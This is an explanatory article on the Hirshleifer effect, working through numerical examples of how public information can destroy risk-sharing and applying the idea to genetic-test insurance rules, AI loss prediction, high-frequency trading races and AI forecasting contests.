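# The Hirshleifer effect: when more information or openness lowers welfare

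## What did Hirshleifer show about the private and social value of information?

The Hirshleifer effect is a loss of welfare that occurs when public information, meaning information that everyone receives at the same time, arrives before people have shared the risk it resolves. For example, once a whole town knows whose house will burn, nobody will sell that owner fire insurance. The loss is in ex ante welfare, which is how well off people expect to be before anyone knows the outcome. Economists named the effect after Jack Hirshleifer of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who described it in a few paragraphs of a 1971 paper. The paper was mainly about how much the value of information to the person who holds it can differ from its social value, the change it brings in the whole community's welfare before subtracting the cost of getting it. He found that the two need not be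 related, since a person can get rich from early news that adds nothing to what society has to consume. Others have since applied both results to insurance and trading, and to the debate over how openly companies should develop AI.

Economists at the time usually worried that markets produce too little research. Kenneth Arrow had explained why in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Invention is risky, and nobody can sell an inventor full insurance against failure without weakening the inventor's incentive to succeed. Inventors also struggle to keep control of the information they produce. Using it in production reveals at least part of it, employees move between firms, and any buyer can reproduce it at little or no cost. If tests show that a metal resists high heat, for example, the inventor could collect the full value of that finding only by charging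 everyone who uses the metal for that property, every later inventor whom the finding prompts to test related metals, and everyone who benefits from those later finds. No workable patent law would let the inventor charge all these people. And because one more user costs nothing, any price above zero excludes people who would have gained. Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, and concluded that government, or some other body not guided by profit and loss, would have to pay for much of it.

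Bergemann and Ottaviani (2022), in *Information markets and nonmarkets*, still begin from Arrow's list of what makes information a peculiar good, and they mention Hirshleifer in a footnote as an important exception.

In *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), Hirshleifer described an incentive to seek information that he thought economists had scarcely noticed. Whoever learns a fact first can trade on it before prices adjust, and can profit at the expense of the people on the other side of the trade. This gives people a reason to look for facts even if the facts are of no use to anyone else. Hirshleifer did not deny that inventors lose much of the value of their work to imitators, which weakens the incentive to seek information, but the chance to profit from trading strengthens it.

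Hirshleifer separated two kinds of knowledge. Foreknowledge is early knowledge of something that everyone will eventually learn, such as next year's weather. Discovery is knowledge of a fact that stays hidden unless someone works to find it, such as the properties of a material or the millionth digit of pi. He began with foreknowledge, the simpler case.

### The corn example

The model has one good, corn, and two dates, now and later. At the later date, one of two states will occur, a with probability 0.6 or b with probability 0.4. Each person owns 100 units of corn now and will receive 200 units later if a occurs, but only 80 if b occurs. People can trade claims that deliver corn in one state and nothing in the other, an idea that comes from Arrow. Fire insurance is a familiar example, since it pays only if there is a fire. Markets work perfectly, and everyone knows what everyone else will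 offer. The model is one of pure exchange, so people can trade what they have but cannot grow, invest or store corn.

To say how well off these people are, Hirshleifer used expected utility. Each amount of corn gets a score, and a person facing an uncertain future weights the score in each state by its probability and adds up. His score is the natural logarithm of the amount, with corn later counting as much as corn now:

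U = ln(corn now) + 0.6 × ln(corn in a) + 0.4 × ln(corn in b)

Logarithms rise more slowly at higher values, so going from 80 units to 140 adds more utility than going from 140 to 200. People with this utility function are therefore risk-averse. The future harvest here averages 152 units, but any of them would trade it for a certain 140. With no information, expected utility is 4.6052 + 0.6 × 5.2983 + 0.4 × 4.3820, or 9.5370.

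Everyone is identical and wants the same trades, so prices must settle where each person is content to keep exactly what he has. With logarithmic utility, the value of an extra unit of corn is one divided by the amount already held. Measured in present corn, a claim on state a must therefore cost 0.6 × 100/200 = 0.3, and a claim on state b must cost 0.4 × 100/80 = 0.5. The claim on b costs more, even though b is less likely, because corn is scarcer in that state. At these prices, a person's whole endowment is worth 100 + 60 + 40 = 200 units of present corn.

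Suppose one person, too small to move prices, secretly learns which state will occur. If it is a, his 80 claims on b will pay nothing, but the market still gives him 40 units of present corn for them. With that he buys 133.3 more claims on a, which gives him 333.3 units later. If the state is b, he sells his a claims for 60 and buys 120 more claims on b, ending with 200. He keeps 100 units of present corn in both cases. Before he learns the state, he puts the probability of a at 0.6, so his expected utility is 0.6 × 10.4143 + 0.4 × 9.9035 = 10.2100.

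He can do better by speculating. On hearing a, he spends his entire wealth of 200 units on 666.7 claims on a at the old price of 0.3, then makes the news public. The price of an a claim jumps to 0.5, which raises his wealth to 333.3, and he sells half of his claims to buy corn for today. Doing the same after hearing b turns 200 into 500, because the price of a b claim rises from 0.5 to 1.25. His expected utility rises to 10.8830, and the whole improvement over the simpler strategy comes from what he eats now.

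Finally, consider the case where everyone hears the news at once, before anybody has made a decision. If the news is a, the price of the claim on a goes to 0.5 and the price of the claim on b goes to zero. If the news is b, the claim on b goes to 1.25 and the claim on a goes to zero. Nobody can sell the worthless claim, because everyone has heard the same news, and at the new prices each person again wants exactly what he already has.

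| What a person learns | Corn now and later, if a | Corn now and later, if b | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100, then 200 | 100, then 80 | 9.5370 |
| The state, in secret | 100, then 333.3 | 100, then 200 | 10.2100 |
| The state, in secret, with speculation | 166.7, then 333.3 | 250, then 200 | 10.8830 |
| The state, along with everyone else | 100, then 200 | 100, then 80 | 9.5370 |

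Utility has no natural unit, but the logarithmic scale lets us express it in corn. Being secretly informed is worth as much to this person as having about 196 units of corn today instead of 100, and being informed and speculating is worth as much as having about 384. The community should pay an outsider nothing for telling everybody.

Public information is worthless but harmless in this example. People who hear that b is coming feel worse off, but the harvest would have been poor whether they heard or not, and averaged over both possible announcements they are exactly as well off as before. They all hold the same corn and fear the same bad year, so they could not have insured one another, and an early announcement destroys no insurance. The harm appears only when people differ and have a reason to trade, and the news reaches them before they have done so.

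In pure exchange, the informed person's gain is other people's loss, since the total amount of corn is fixed. Any real resources spent on getting the news early are therefore wasted from the community's point of view. Hirshleifer compared this to mining gold to increase the money supply, which is wasteful because prices adjust and the larger quantity of money is no more useful than the smaller one was. Spending to spread the news is just as wasteful here, although a speculator who has already bought has a strong incentive to do it. A third way to profit is to sell the information itself, which frees the holder from the limits of his own wealth. But anyone can claim to know the future, so a genuine forecaster may find it hard to convince a buyer.

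### What changes when people can produce

An economy without production is an odd setting for judging the value of information, and Hirshleifer next allows production. Each person can give up one unit of corn now to get 2.5 units later, but must choose in advance whether the extra corn will arrive in state a or state b.

Without information, everyone chooses b. *Notes on the Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer 1967), an early draft of the argument, gives the break-even points. At prices of 0.3 for a and 0.5 for b, an investment of one unit must return more than 3.3 units in a or more than 2 in b to be worthwhile. The yield is 2.5, so only b is worthwhile. People therefore have 99 units now, 200 in a and 82.5 in b. When everyone invests, prices fall slightly, to 0.297 and 0.480, but not enough to change anyone's choice.

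Public news that state a will occur now does some good, because it changes how people invest. The price of the state-a claim rises to 0.5, so the investment that pays in a becomes worth 1.25 units of present corn, and everyone switches to it. The community ends up with 202.5 units of corn per person in state a instead of 200.

The secretly informed person behaves differently. He knows that a will occur, but he invests for b. Market prices have not moved, so his 2.5 claims on b still sell for 1.25 units of present corn, which buys more than 4 claims on a. Investing for a directly would have given him only 2.5. He therefore puts real corn into a project that he knows will yield nothing, and sells the result to people who do not know. He ends with 337.5 units in state a, none of which comes from better production.

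On the logarithmic scale, public information raises each person's expected utility from 9.5392 to 9.5467, while private information raises its holder's to about 10.2124, a gain about ninety times as large. This ratio depends heavily on the numbers chosen. People can invest only one unit in a hundred, which leaves little for information to improve, and a larger opportunity would narrow the gap. But the scale doesn't affect which way the informed person invests. As long as prices have not moved, they give him no reason to redirect his investment.

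A speculator has reason to publicize his news once he has bought, and if others learn it before committing their investments, they can invest better. In a world with production, private effort to learn things early therefore has some social benefit to weigh against the resources it uses. Hirshleifer concluded only that there may or may not be too much of this effort.

### Discovery and the cotton gin

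Scientific research mostly seeks discoveries. Hirshleifer's example is an alloy with a melting point so high that it would make cheap thermonuclear power feasible. People learn the weather just by waiting, but they will not learn that way whether the alloy is possible, so a lack of news is a bad sign. An investor deciding whether to build something that depends on cheap power needs the alloy to be possible and somebody to make it in time, which is less likely than the alloy merely being possible. The earlier reasoning applies once the probabilities refer to both conditions being met. A researcher who succeeds can buy assets that will rise in price and sell those that will fall before telling anyone about the discovery.

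Hirshleifer wrote only that the private incentive to discover "may quite possibly be in excess". The Uneasy Money blog post *Hirshleifer on the Private and Social Value of Information* takes this to mean that the incentive always exceeds the social value. Hirshleifer's caution seems right, because a discovery can bring benefits far larger than anything its discoverer could win by trading.

Hirshleifer's historical example is Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794 and then spent years and a great deal of money trying to enforce the patent, largely without success. The traditional view treats him as an underpaid inventor, though the enormous growth in cotton production would have been much slower if he had got the terms he wanted. Whitney could also have profited from knowing about his machine before anyone else, since it was bound to affect the prices of cotton, land that could grow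 it and enslaved people, as well as the prospects of warehouses, shippers, textile makers and the competing wool trade. Apparently he did not use this advantage, though others probably did.

In Hirshleifer's account, an invention has two kinds of effect. The technological effect is the improvement in production, such as making the same cloth at lower cost or making more of it. The pecuniary effects are shifts in wealth caused by price changes. If cotton land doubles in value, whoever bought it early gains what the seller missed, but this transfer doesn't make the country richer. An ideal patent, which would let its holder charge each user exactly what the invention was worth to that user, would give the inventor the whole technological gain. Economists had treated that as the right reward, but it is too much if the inventor can also capture some of the pecuniary effects by speculating.

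Uneasy Money objects that a perpetual patent overpays even an inventor who never speculates. Counting the entire technological gain as the inventor's contribution assumes that nobody else would ever have made the invention. If someone else would have made it five years later, society owes the inventor for only five years of benefits. The objection is fair, and it also blurs the line between invention and foreknowledge, because an invention that a rival is about to make anyway looks much like foreknowledge.

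Hirshleifer's view of patents changed between the two versions of the paper. In 1967 he thought that private effort produces too much information and spreads too little of it, so he favoured patents, which reward inventors on condition that they disclose their inventions. His argument also favoured industrial espionage, which he suggested the government might subsidise. He dropped this argument from the published paper. There he considered the opposite extreme, in which speculative profits are so large that society can do without patents, and found no general answer, because the size of the technological gain has no necessary connection to the size of the price changes. For example, a small improvement in locomotives might send a railway along a different route, enriching landowners on the new route and ruining those on the old one.

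Speculation also has practical limits. An inventor working alone can bet only as much money as he can raise, and he will struggle to sell a share in a secret. Whitney also could not be sure that the price of cotton would fall, because many other things affect it and no market would let him insure against each of them. In *Speculative Profits, Innovation and Growth*, Zanchettin and Denicolo (2016) built Hirshleifer's argument into a model of economic growth and confirmed that speculative profits can cause excessive research when they come on top of patent rents. They doubted his further suggestion that the same could happen in a perfectly competitive economy.

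Hirshleifer called his own position agnostic. He thought the possibility of speculative profit seriously weakened the usual argument for patents, but he could not show that inventors need no protection at all. Inventors might earn more than enough from trading on their knowledge to induce them to invent, or they might earn much too little.

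## When does public information make people worse off by preventing insurance?

Everyone in the corn example was alike, so there was no insurance for an early announcement to prevent. Now suppose there are two farmers, one of whom will harvest 200 bushels and the other 50. Each has an even chance of being the lucky one, and both have logarithmic utility. Before they know who is lucky, they can agree to split the 250 bushels evenly, so that each gets 125 for certain. If somebody announces the result first, the lucky farmer has no reason to agree, because the unlucky one can no longer offer him a share of a possible good harvest in return.

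A farmer who expects the announcement to come first therefore faces an even chance of 200 or 50 bushels, although the valley produces 250 in either case. His expected utility is 0.5 × ln 200 + 0.5 × ln 50, or 4.605, which is the logarithm of 100, so the gamble is worth the same to him as a certain 100 bushels. The deal would have given him 125, so each farmer would give up to 25 bushels to keep the result secret until they have signed.

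Hirshleifer showed that in pure exchange, news that will arrive before risk-averse people trade adds uncertainty about who will be rich to the existing uncertainty about the harvest. The community would pay an informed outsider to stay silent until trading is over. He thought this timing less realistic than one in which people trade before the news comes out. People who have already signed a contract lose nothing. If the announcement comes the day after the farmers make their deal, both still have 125. The Hirshleifer effect thus depends on a sequence of events that he used mainly for illustration. His view of which timing is more realistic is reasonable for news about next month's weather, but less so for news about a gene, which a person already carries before he is able to sign a contract.

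Real forecasts are also seldom certain. Suppose a forecaster picks the lucky farmer correctly 80% of the time. The farmer he picks now expects 170 bushels on average and the other expects 80, and each can still trade his remaining risk for that average at fair odds. Before the forecast, an even chance of 170 or 80 is worth about 117 bushels, so the forecast leaves each farmer about 8 bushels worse off. The loss is less than one bushel each if the forecaster is right 60% of the time, and about 15 if he is right 90% of the time. Most of the harm comes as forecasts approach certainty.

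### When better decisions make up for lost insurance

So far the farmers could do nothing useful with the news. Suppose it also helps them plant better and multiplies both harvests by k. Without insurance, each farmer then has an even chance of 200k or 50k, which is worth as much to them as a guaranteed 100k. Insurance with no announcement is worth 125, so the announcement is better if k exceeds 1.25. The table uses k = 1.2, which is below that threshold.

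| What happens | Each farmer's corn | Equivalent certain amount |
|---|---|---|
| They insure, and hear nothing | 125 | 125 |
| They hear the result before insuring | 200 or 50 | 100 |
| They hear it before insuring, and plant better | 240 or 60 | 120 |
| They insure, then hear it in time to plant better | 150 | 150 |

If the farmers must choose between news and insurance, they should choose insurance here. But they do best with both, which they can have as long as they sign insurance contracts before hearing the news.

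In *Incomplete risk sharing arrangements and the value of information*, Eckwert and Zilcha (2003) describe the value of information as the result of these two opposing effects. The Blackwell effect is the gain from better decisions. It is named after David Blackwell, who in 1951 compared sources of information for a single decision-maker. A person deciding alone can always ignore what he learns, so free information cannot make him worse off. The Hirshleifer effect works in the opposite direction, because a farmer who wants to share risk with his neighbour cannot make the neighbour ignore the news.

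Which effect is larger depends partly on how much people dislike risk. Economists measure this with relative risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher for more cautious people. At an index of 0.5, the farmers' gamble is worth 112.5 bushels and k must exceed only 1.11. At an index of 2, the gamble is worth 80 bushels and k must exceed 1.56. Eckwert and Zilcha found that in their economy with production, information about risks that people cannot trade always has positive value, since it destroys no insurance. Information about tradable risks can have negative value once risk aversion passes a low critical level, which they put below 0.5 in their model.

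In an earlier version of the paper, Eckwert and Zilcha (1999) gave the rule of thumb that information tends to be worth less the better an economy already shares its risks. They also found that it can have negative value even without markets for sharing risk. Gaballo and Ordoñez (2021), in *The Two Faces of Information*, show how news can remove protection that nobody sells as insurance. A farmer who learns that his harvest will fail can self-insure by saving or planting something else. But while nobody knew whose harvest would fail, he could also have protected himself by selling part of his field at an average price. Once everyone knows that his harvest will fail, the field sells only for its actual value. Where this market protection is better than self-insurance, public information is undesirable even if it is free and exact.

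### How general is the loss?

Schlee (2001), in *The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements*, proved that better information makes everyone worse off when people share risks in competitive markets and the economy has a representative agent, except when people are identical and so lose nothing. An economy has a representative agent when its total demand for goods in each possible state matches the demand of one imaginary person who owns everything. In the example of the two farmers, this person owns both farms and will have 250 bushels whoever is lucky, so he doesn't care whether the result comes out early, although each real farmer would give up 25 bushels to prevent it. Schlee warned that a model with a representative agent might therefore badly misstate how better information affects welfare, even if it predicts other things well.

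Schlee's result concerns markets that share risk efficiently. Most people can insure only some of their risks, and in that case news about one risk can make it easier to insure another. Gottardi and Rahi (2012), in *Value of Information in Competitive Economies with Incomplete Markets*, built an example with two people, two assets and two income shocks, which we can call rain and pests. Each shock moves income from one person to the other without changing the total. The two people can insure most of the rain risk by buying one asset and selling the other. The same assets could protect them against pests, but the direction of the trade depends on which person the rain favours, so they can't tell which way to trade until they know about the rain.

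In this example, the benefit of insuring a shock is proportional to the square of its size. If the rain shock is 10 and the pest shock is 5, full insurance would be worth 100 for rain and 25 for pests. Suppose the available assets deliver nine tenths of the rain benefit, or 90, and none of the pest benefit. An announcement about rain ends the rain insurance but lets the two people insure fully against pests, so their benefit falls from 90 to 25. An announcement about pests removes no insurance, since they had none against pests, and lets them insure fully against rain, so their benefit rises from 90 to 100. If the pest shock were also 10, the announcement about rain would help too, raising their benefit from 90 to 100.

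Gottardi and Rahi then proved a similar result for almost every economy whose markets are incomplete enough. In these economies, some change in public information would make everyone better off and another would make everyone worse off. The proof requires the number of possible states to be at least twice the number of assets times the number of people, and the number of assets to be at least the number of people minus one. The theorem is of little practical use to a regulator because it does not identify which announcements help.

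Their other theorem is more useful for policy. It concerns a planner who has the same assets and news as the market but can assign people's holdings directly. For almost any economy with incomplete markets and any change in information, this planner could make everyone better off than before. The planner can keep the old insurance in force after the news arrives and use the news to improve on it. Competitive markets can't do this, because the news changes prices and people can no longer afford the trades that used to protect them. In the farmers' case, the planner would enforce the split of 125 each. Compulsory insurance at a common premium works much the same way, because people who learn that they are safe must keep paying.

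*Risk Sharing With Private and Public Information* (Denderski and Stoltenberg, 2017) studies voluntary insurance agreements, which anyone can leave. People having a good year are tempted to stop paying into the shared pool, so the agreement has to offer them enough to stay. Each person also has a private forecast of their own income. Someone who expects a bad year gains by pretending to expect a good one, because a person with good prospects can more credibly threaten to leave. Giving people a reason to be honest uses up resources that could have gone into insurance. Public forecasts reduce the resources needed for this, but they also destroy some insurance through the Hirshleifer effect. If private forecasts are precise enough, the benefit is larger than the loss, and better public information improves risk-sharing.

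Denderski and Stoltenberg applied the model to 70 countries that share the risk of fluctuations in national income. Countries with poor public data and countries with good data shared risk about equally well, and both groups did better than those in the middle. Denderski and Stoltenberg attributed this pattern to differences in how secretive countries are, rather than to any harm from moving from poor to middling data. They calculated that better public data would improve risk-sharing in every group, and that disclosure by the countries themselves would do ten times as much good as better forecasts from the International Monetary Fund. These conclusions depend heavily on the model, because nobody can observe how precise a government's private forecasts are, and they inferred that precision by fitting the model to consumption data.

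### Adverse selection and the unveiling hazard

The Hirshleifer effect requires both sides of a bargain to know the same thing. If only one side knows, the problem is adverse selection, in which the people most eager to buy insurance are those who know they will need it. Suppose one of the farmers secretly learns the result. He will agree to split the harvests only if his own will be 50, and a neighbour who realises this should refuse any deal he proposes. Telling the neighbour the result removes the informed farmer's advantage, but it doesn't restore the insurance, because two farmers who both know the result have no risk left to insure.

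The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), a catalogue of ways true information can do harm, treats the two problems separately. His example of adverse selection is a country where buyers of health insurance know their genetic risks but the law hides those risks from insurers. High-risk people buy more cover, premiums rise, low-risk people leave, and in the extreme case the market collapses. Bostrom adds that genetic information is unlikely to have such a drastic effect, because much of the variation in health comes from chance and other non-genetic causes.

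Discussing shared information, Bostrom remarks that if insurance served only to reduce uncertainty about future income or welfare, perfect predictability would remove both the possibility of insurance and the need for it, and "no harm would be done". The example of the two farmers shows the problem with this. After the announcement, neither farmer is uncertain about anything, so in that sense neither needs insurance. But one of them has 50 bushels instead of the 125 he would have had with insurance, and before the announcement each had an even chance of being that farmer. Judged by ex ante welfare, the announcement leaves each of them 25 bushels worse off. Bostrom's remark would be right if risk were bad only because it makes planning difficult, since a forecast removes that difficulty. It is wrong for people who mind being poor more than they enjoy being rich.

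Bostrom adds that insurance has other functions, such as redistributive justice, in which the fortunate subsidise the unfortunate. This describes much of the same loss as a matter of justice, but each farmer would have paid to prevent the announcement out of self-interest alone.

Bostrom calls the general danger the unveiling hazard. Some markets and policies work only while people share a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's term for a position in which nobody knows what place they will have in society. Bostrom suggests that rich people might support a safety net less if they were sure that neither they nor their grandchildren would ever use it, and that people certain they would never belong to a persecuted minority might care less about minority rights. The unveiling hazard is wider than the Hirshleifer effect because it covers political support as well as trade. It could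 also apply to agreements among AI developers to share gains. Bostrom offers these cases as possibilities and doesn't estimate how likely or large the harm would be.

### Genetic tests

If insurers may see genetic test results, people with bad results pay more or get no cover, and nobody can insure against receiving a bad result. If the law bars insurers from seeing them, people with bad results can buy at the ordinary price, which makes adverse selection possible. Life insurers fear adverse selection. InsuranceNewsNet's *State genetic information bans not necessary, life insurance lobbyists say* quotes an industry representative who calls "us knowing what the applicant knows" the critical foundation of individually priced policies.

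People can avoid the first problem by buying insurance before they take the test. *Genetic discrimination by Australian insurance companies*, a survey of consumers, found that many respondents already had some cover when they took a test, and counsellors in Australia commonly raise the subject beforehand. Very few obtained life insurance at standard rates after a positive result. Half of those who reported difficulties had never had cancer and were following the recommended steps to prevent it, which often brought their risk below the population average, but insurers still refused them or charged them extra. Prevention therefore did not reliably restore cover for the people surveyed, though a survey of this kind can't show how often that happens in the whole population.

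*Massively Parallel Sequencing for Rare Genetic Disorders* (2021), a review of genetic testing, reports that fear of insurers deters people from tests that their doctors have good reason to recommend. Like the farmers who pay for silence, these people protect themselves by avoiding information, but they can lose much more than 25 bushels because they also give up the chance to prevent the disease.

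Many governments have responded by restricting insurers. Canada's 2017 law prohibits insurers from using genetic test results without the person's express consent, according to the *Study protocol* (2021) of A-GLIMMER, a project that monitors Australia's limits on genetic tests in life insurance. The US federal law of 2008 covers health insurance and employment but not life insurance. Some states have partly filled this gap. Florida bars life insurers from asking for genetic information, and the ALS Association welcomed a new California law in *Governor Newsom Signs Landmark Genetic Privacy Act, Protecting Californians from Insurance Discrimination* (2026). Laws about genes may not cover other ways of predicting disease. Penn LDI's *Biomarker Tests and Gaps in Legal Protection* (2026) describes gaps in US protection for people whose biomarker tests predict diseases such as Alzheimer's.

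Evidence on how these restrictions affect insurance markets is thin. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *The Potential Economic Impact of a Ban on the Use of Genetic Information for Life and Health Insurance* (2012) concluded that too few people had sufficiently informative test results for a ban to have serious or even perceptible consequences, though this could change as testing spread. *Future implications of polygenic risk scores for life insurance underwriting* (2024) reports that both experts hired by the Commissioner expected a negligible effect in the medium term. These forecasts predate Canada's law and did not cover polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genes. According to *Future implications*, those scores will probably have little effect on the market because they predict disease less well than tests for single genes. The farmers' numbers support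 that reasoning, since a forecast that is right 60% of the time made them barely worse off.

Restrictions may also fail to protect people as intended. *Massively Parallel Sequencing* cites a study in which carriers of harmful variants in BRCA1 and BRCA2, genes linked to breast and ovarian cancer, still had difficulty getting insurance after the UK introduced its moratorium.

### AI prediction of losses

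Predictions can also prevent people from insuring against fires and storms if they become accurate enough. In the Wisconsin School of Business's *The Crystal Ball Paradox* (2026), Justin Sydnor, a professor of risk and insurance, imagines AI that predicts three to six months ahead which houses will burn or suffer hail damage. An insurer would have to charge the owner of such a house the full cost of the loss, so the policy would be pointless. Existing policies would still protect owners, but many owners would have to renew after the forecast. Longer contracts would reduce this danger if insurers could not cancel them and customers with safe houses did not leave.

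Sydnor would rather see insurers use the technology to prevent losses than to pick out the best customers. In the farmers' example, prevention would make up for the lost insurance if the announcement let the unlucky farmer save only 28 of the 150 bushels by which his harvest falls short of his neighbour's. He would then have 78 bushels, and an even chance of 200 bushels or 78 is worth about as much as a certain 125. Better planting for both farmers would have to produce 62.5 extra bushels to do the same. Prevention takes less corn because all of it goes to the farmer who has least. A warning could therefore be worth more than the insurance it destroys if it comes in time to stop a house fire, but it only does harm if it comes too late to prevent any damage.

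Laboratory evidence on the Hirshleifer effect is thin too. *On Information and the Demand for Insurance* (Gandhi, Samek and Serrano-Padial, 2020) reports two large surveys and a laboratory experiment in which people would pay more for insurance when they were unsure of the risk than when they knew it. This suggests that an insurer with better predictions could profit from its customers' ignorance. But the finding is about uncertainty over the odds of a loss. A direct test of the Hirshleifer effect would let people trade insurance with and without an early announcement of who will suffer the loss.

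Competition can also discourage insurers from investing in prevention. Chan (2026), in *Risk Design*, points out that the plan with the best prevention may attract the customers most likely to need it. An insurer then has to weaken its prevention, stop using different plans to separate high-risk from low-risk customers, or subsidise the high-risk customers who join. This problem arises only if high-risk people value the prevention more than others do. Broader cover can encourage prevention, because the insurer keeps more of the savings from lower claims. If insurers cut prevention services and patients or firms can't buy them elsewhere, more avoidable losses occur.

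Governments often pay health plans more for enrolling sick people, so that plans have less reason to avoid them. Chan (2026), in *Dynamic Risk Adjustment in Markets with Persistent Risk and Manipulable Signals*, argues that more accurate predictions of each person's spending can make this system worse. If the government recalculates the payment every year, a plan that keeps someone healthy may receive less for that person the next year, which weakens its incentive to prevent illness.

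## Do forecasting and trading races waste resources, and does AI make them worse?

The secretly informed person in the corn example had no rivals. In practice, several firms will look for early news if it is worth money. They enter an information race, in which rivals spend money to know something first and much of the winner's gain is other people's loss. Suppose that whoever first learns the size of next year's harvest can make $100 by trading with people who have not heard. A firm must spend $20 on research to have a chance, and every firm that does is equally likely to be first. If two compete, each expects to win $50 for its $20, so a third joins, and others follow until there are five. Each then expects to win $20, exactly what it spends. Together the five firms spend $100 competing for $100 that comes from other traders.

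The prize in these races only changes hands, so the waste is whatever the people doing the research could have produced instead. The waste is smaller if one firm has a lasting advantage, because rivals who expect to lose stay out and the leader keeps part of the prize as profit instead of spending it all on research. The waste is larger if firms overestimate their chances of winning.

### Horse races and prediction markets

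Hirshleifer illustrated the effect of overconfidence with a horse race. The race costs $100 to run, and knowing which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society, because it helps to improve the breed. An owner who is sure that his horse is the fastest expects to gain $90 by betting on it, which is not enough to pay for the race. But two such owners can split the cost. Each pays $50 and expects to come out $40 ahead. Their bets only move money around, so whichever horse wins, the community has spent $100 to learn something worth $5. (This leaves out the pleasure of watching.)

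The two farmers agree about the odds and want insurance, so they would have paid to prevent an announcement. The horse owners pay to produce one because they disagree about the odds and want to bet. Hirshleifer thought the betting motive was probably the more important, and expected it to lead people to spend far more on public information than the information is worth.

Prediction markets work in a similar way. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 50 cents implies a probability of about 50%. Someone who puts the probability at 70% will buy at that price from someone who puts it at 30%. Each expects to gain 20 cents, and each may spend time and money on research before betting. Everyone else can read the resulting price for free. Whether the research is worth that time and money to society depends on the question. A better forecast of an epidemic could help hospitals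 prepare, but a better forecast of a football match is of little use to anyone who isn't betting.

### High-frequency trading

The best measurements of an information race come from stock exchanges. Most exchanges keep a list of standing offers to buy and sell, and process new requests one at a time in order of arrival. When the price of a contract on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, jumps in Chicago, offers elsewhere to sell related shares at the old price become too cheap. Fast traders rush to accept them while the people who made them rush to cancel. Everyone can see the news, so the winner's only advantage is reacting a tiny fraction of a second sooner. Economists call profiting from this advantage latency arbitrage.

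*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, by Budish, Cramton and Shim, blames the race for speed on the design of the exchanges. In their 2015 model, one firm profits even if all firms see the news at the same instant and have identical equipment, because the exchange processes requests one at a time. Each of N equally fast firms can expect 1/N of the prize, as in the harvest example. Firms therefore pay for microwave links between cities, special hardware and space next to the exchange's computers. People who post standing offers expect to lose money to faster traders, so they widen the gap between their buying and selling prices, and ordinary investors pay the difference.

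These races had been hard to measure because public trading records leave out failed attempts to trade or cancel. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used the London Stock Exchange's message records, which include them. The data covered about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015, for the 350 largest listed companies in the UK. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to act on the same offer at almost the same time and at least one succeeded and one failed.

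For each of the 100 largest companies, they found about 537 races a day, or roughly one a minute. Most often the winner beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares, or 44% under the broadest definition of a race. The average race was worth about £2. Six firms won 82% of the races, and much of what they won came from slower traders who had posted offers.

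The winners' profits came to about 0.0053% of the value of all trading outside the races, or £5.30 on a trade of £100,000. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that ending the races would save investors this amount, about 17% of what they paid to trade immediately. Extrapolating to stock markets worldwide, they estimated that about $5 billion a year was at stake in the races, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

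The $5 billion is what firms win in the races, and nobody knows how much of it they spend on speed. Six firms win so many of the races that others must find it hard to join, so some of the money is probably profit rather than waste. The global figure is based on nine weeks of data from one exchange, though it leaves out bonds, currencies and other assets in which firms run similar races.

Cramton and colleagues proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and execute them together at a single price. A firm that is 10 millionths of a second faster than its rivals would benefit only when news arrived just before the cutoff, in time for its order but too late for theirs. If news arrives at random, this would happen one time in 10,000. Otherwise the firms would have to compete on price. The proposal would keep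 computerised trading, which has made it much cheaper to buy and sell shares since the 1990s, but remove most of the reward for tiny gains in speed.

### When is earlier knowledge useful?

Once speculators have bought, they have a reason to publicise their news, which can improve other people's investments. Suppose a firm learns in March that the harvest will be poor and buys claims on corn. The price rises, and farmers plant more. If the firm learns the same thing an hour before an official crop report, it can make the same profit, but nobody plants anything extra. Earlier knowledge brings this benefit only if it changes a productive decision, such as what to plant, build or store.

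Races over millionths of a second fail this test, since no company could change its plans in that time. Research into a firm's prospects over the next year may pass it, but the resulting improvement must also cover what all the rivals spent. The horse race helps breeders by $5 but costs $100. If five firms do the same research to learn about the harvest in March, farmers benefit only once.

Speculators also have a reason to hide news that would hurt their bets. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, mentions bettors who threatened journalists to stop them from reporting information that would make the bettors lose, but it calls such cases rare.

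### How well do AI systems forecast and trade?

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on standard questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus in which ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance. The professionals had led by 1.25 points in the spring and by about 20 in the second quarter of 2025. The choice of bots still matters, because a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by about 12 points. Four of the professionals beat every individual bot.

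In the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and bots, humans took the first two places in spring 2026 and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. Forecasters on Metaculus gave bots a 15% chance of winning the summer cup. De Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot was in first place by 20 August. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cited the cup as an example of AI forecasters equalling or beating the best human forecasters.

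The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports similar results on another test. It finds no statistically significant difference between the best AI systems and superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time.

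An AI that forecasts as well as the best people won't necessarily make a profit, because a trader has to beat the market price. The evidence that AI can do so is mostly anecdotal. Astral Codex Ten quotes one founder who said his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, and another who said his company's AI was beating the stock market by 25%. Both founders have a product to sell, and neither story comes with a trading record. When Alexander asked the Kalshi founder whether he could do it again, he said no, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and people with similar systems were starting to compete for the rest.

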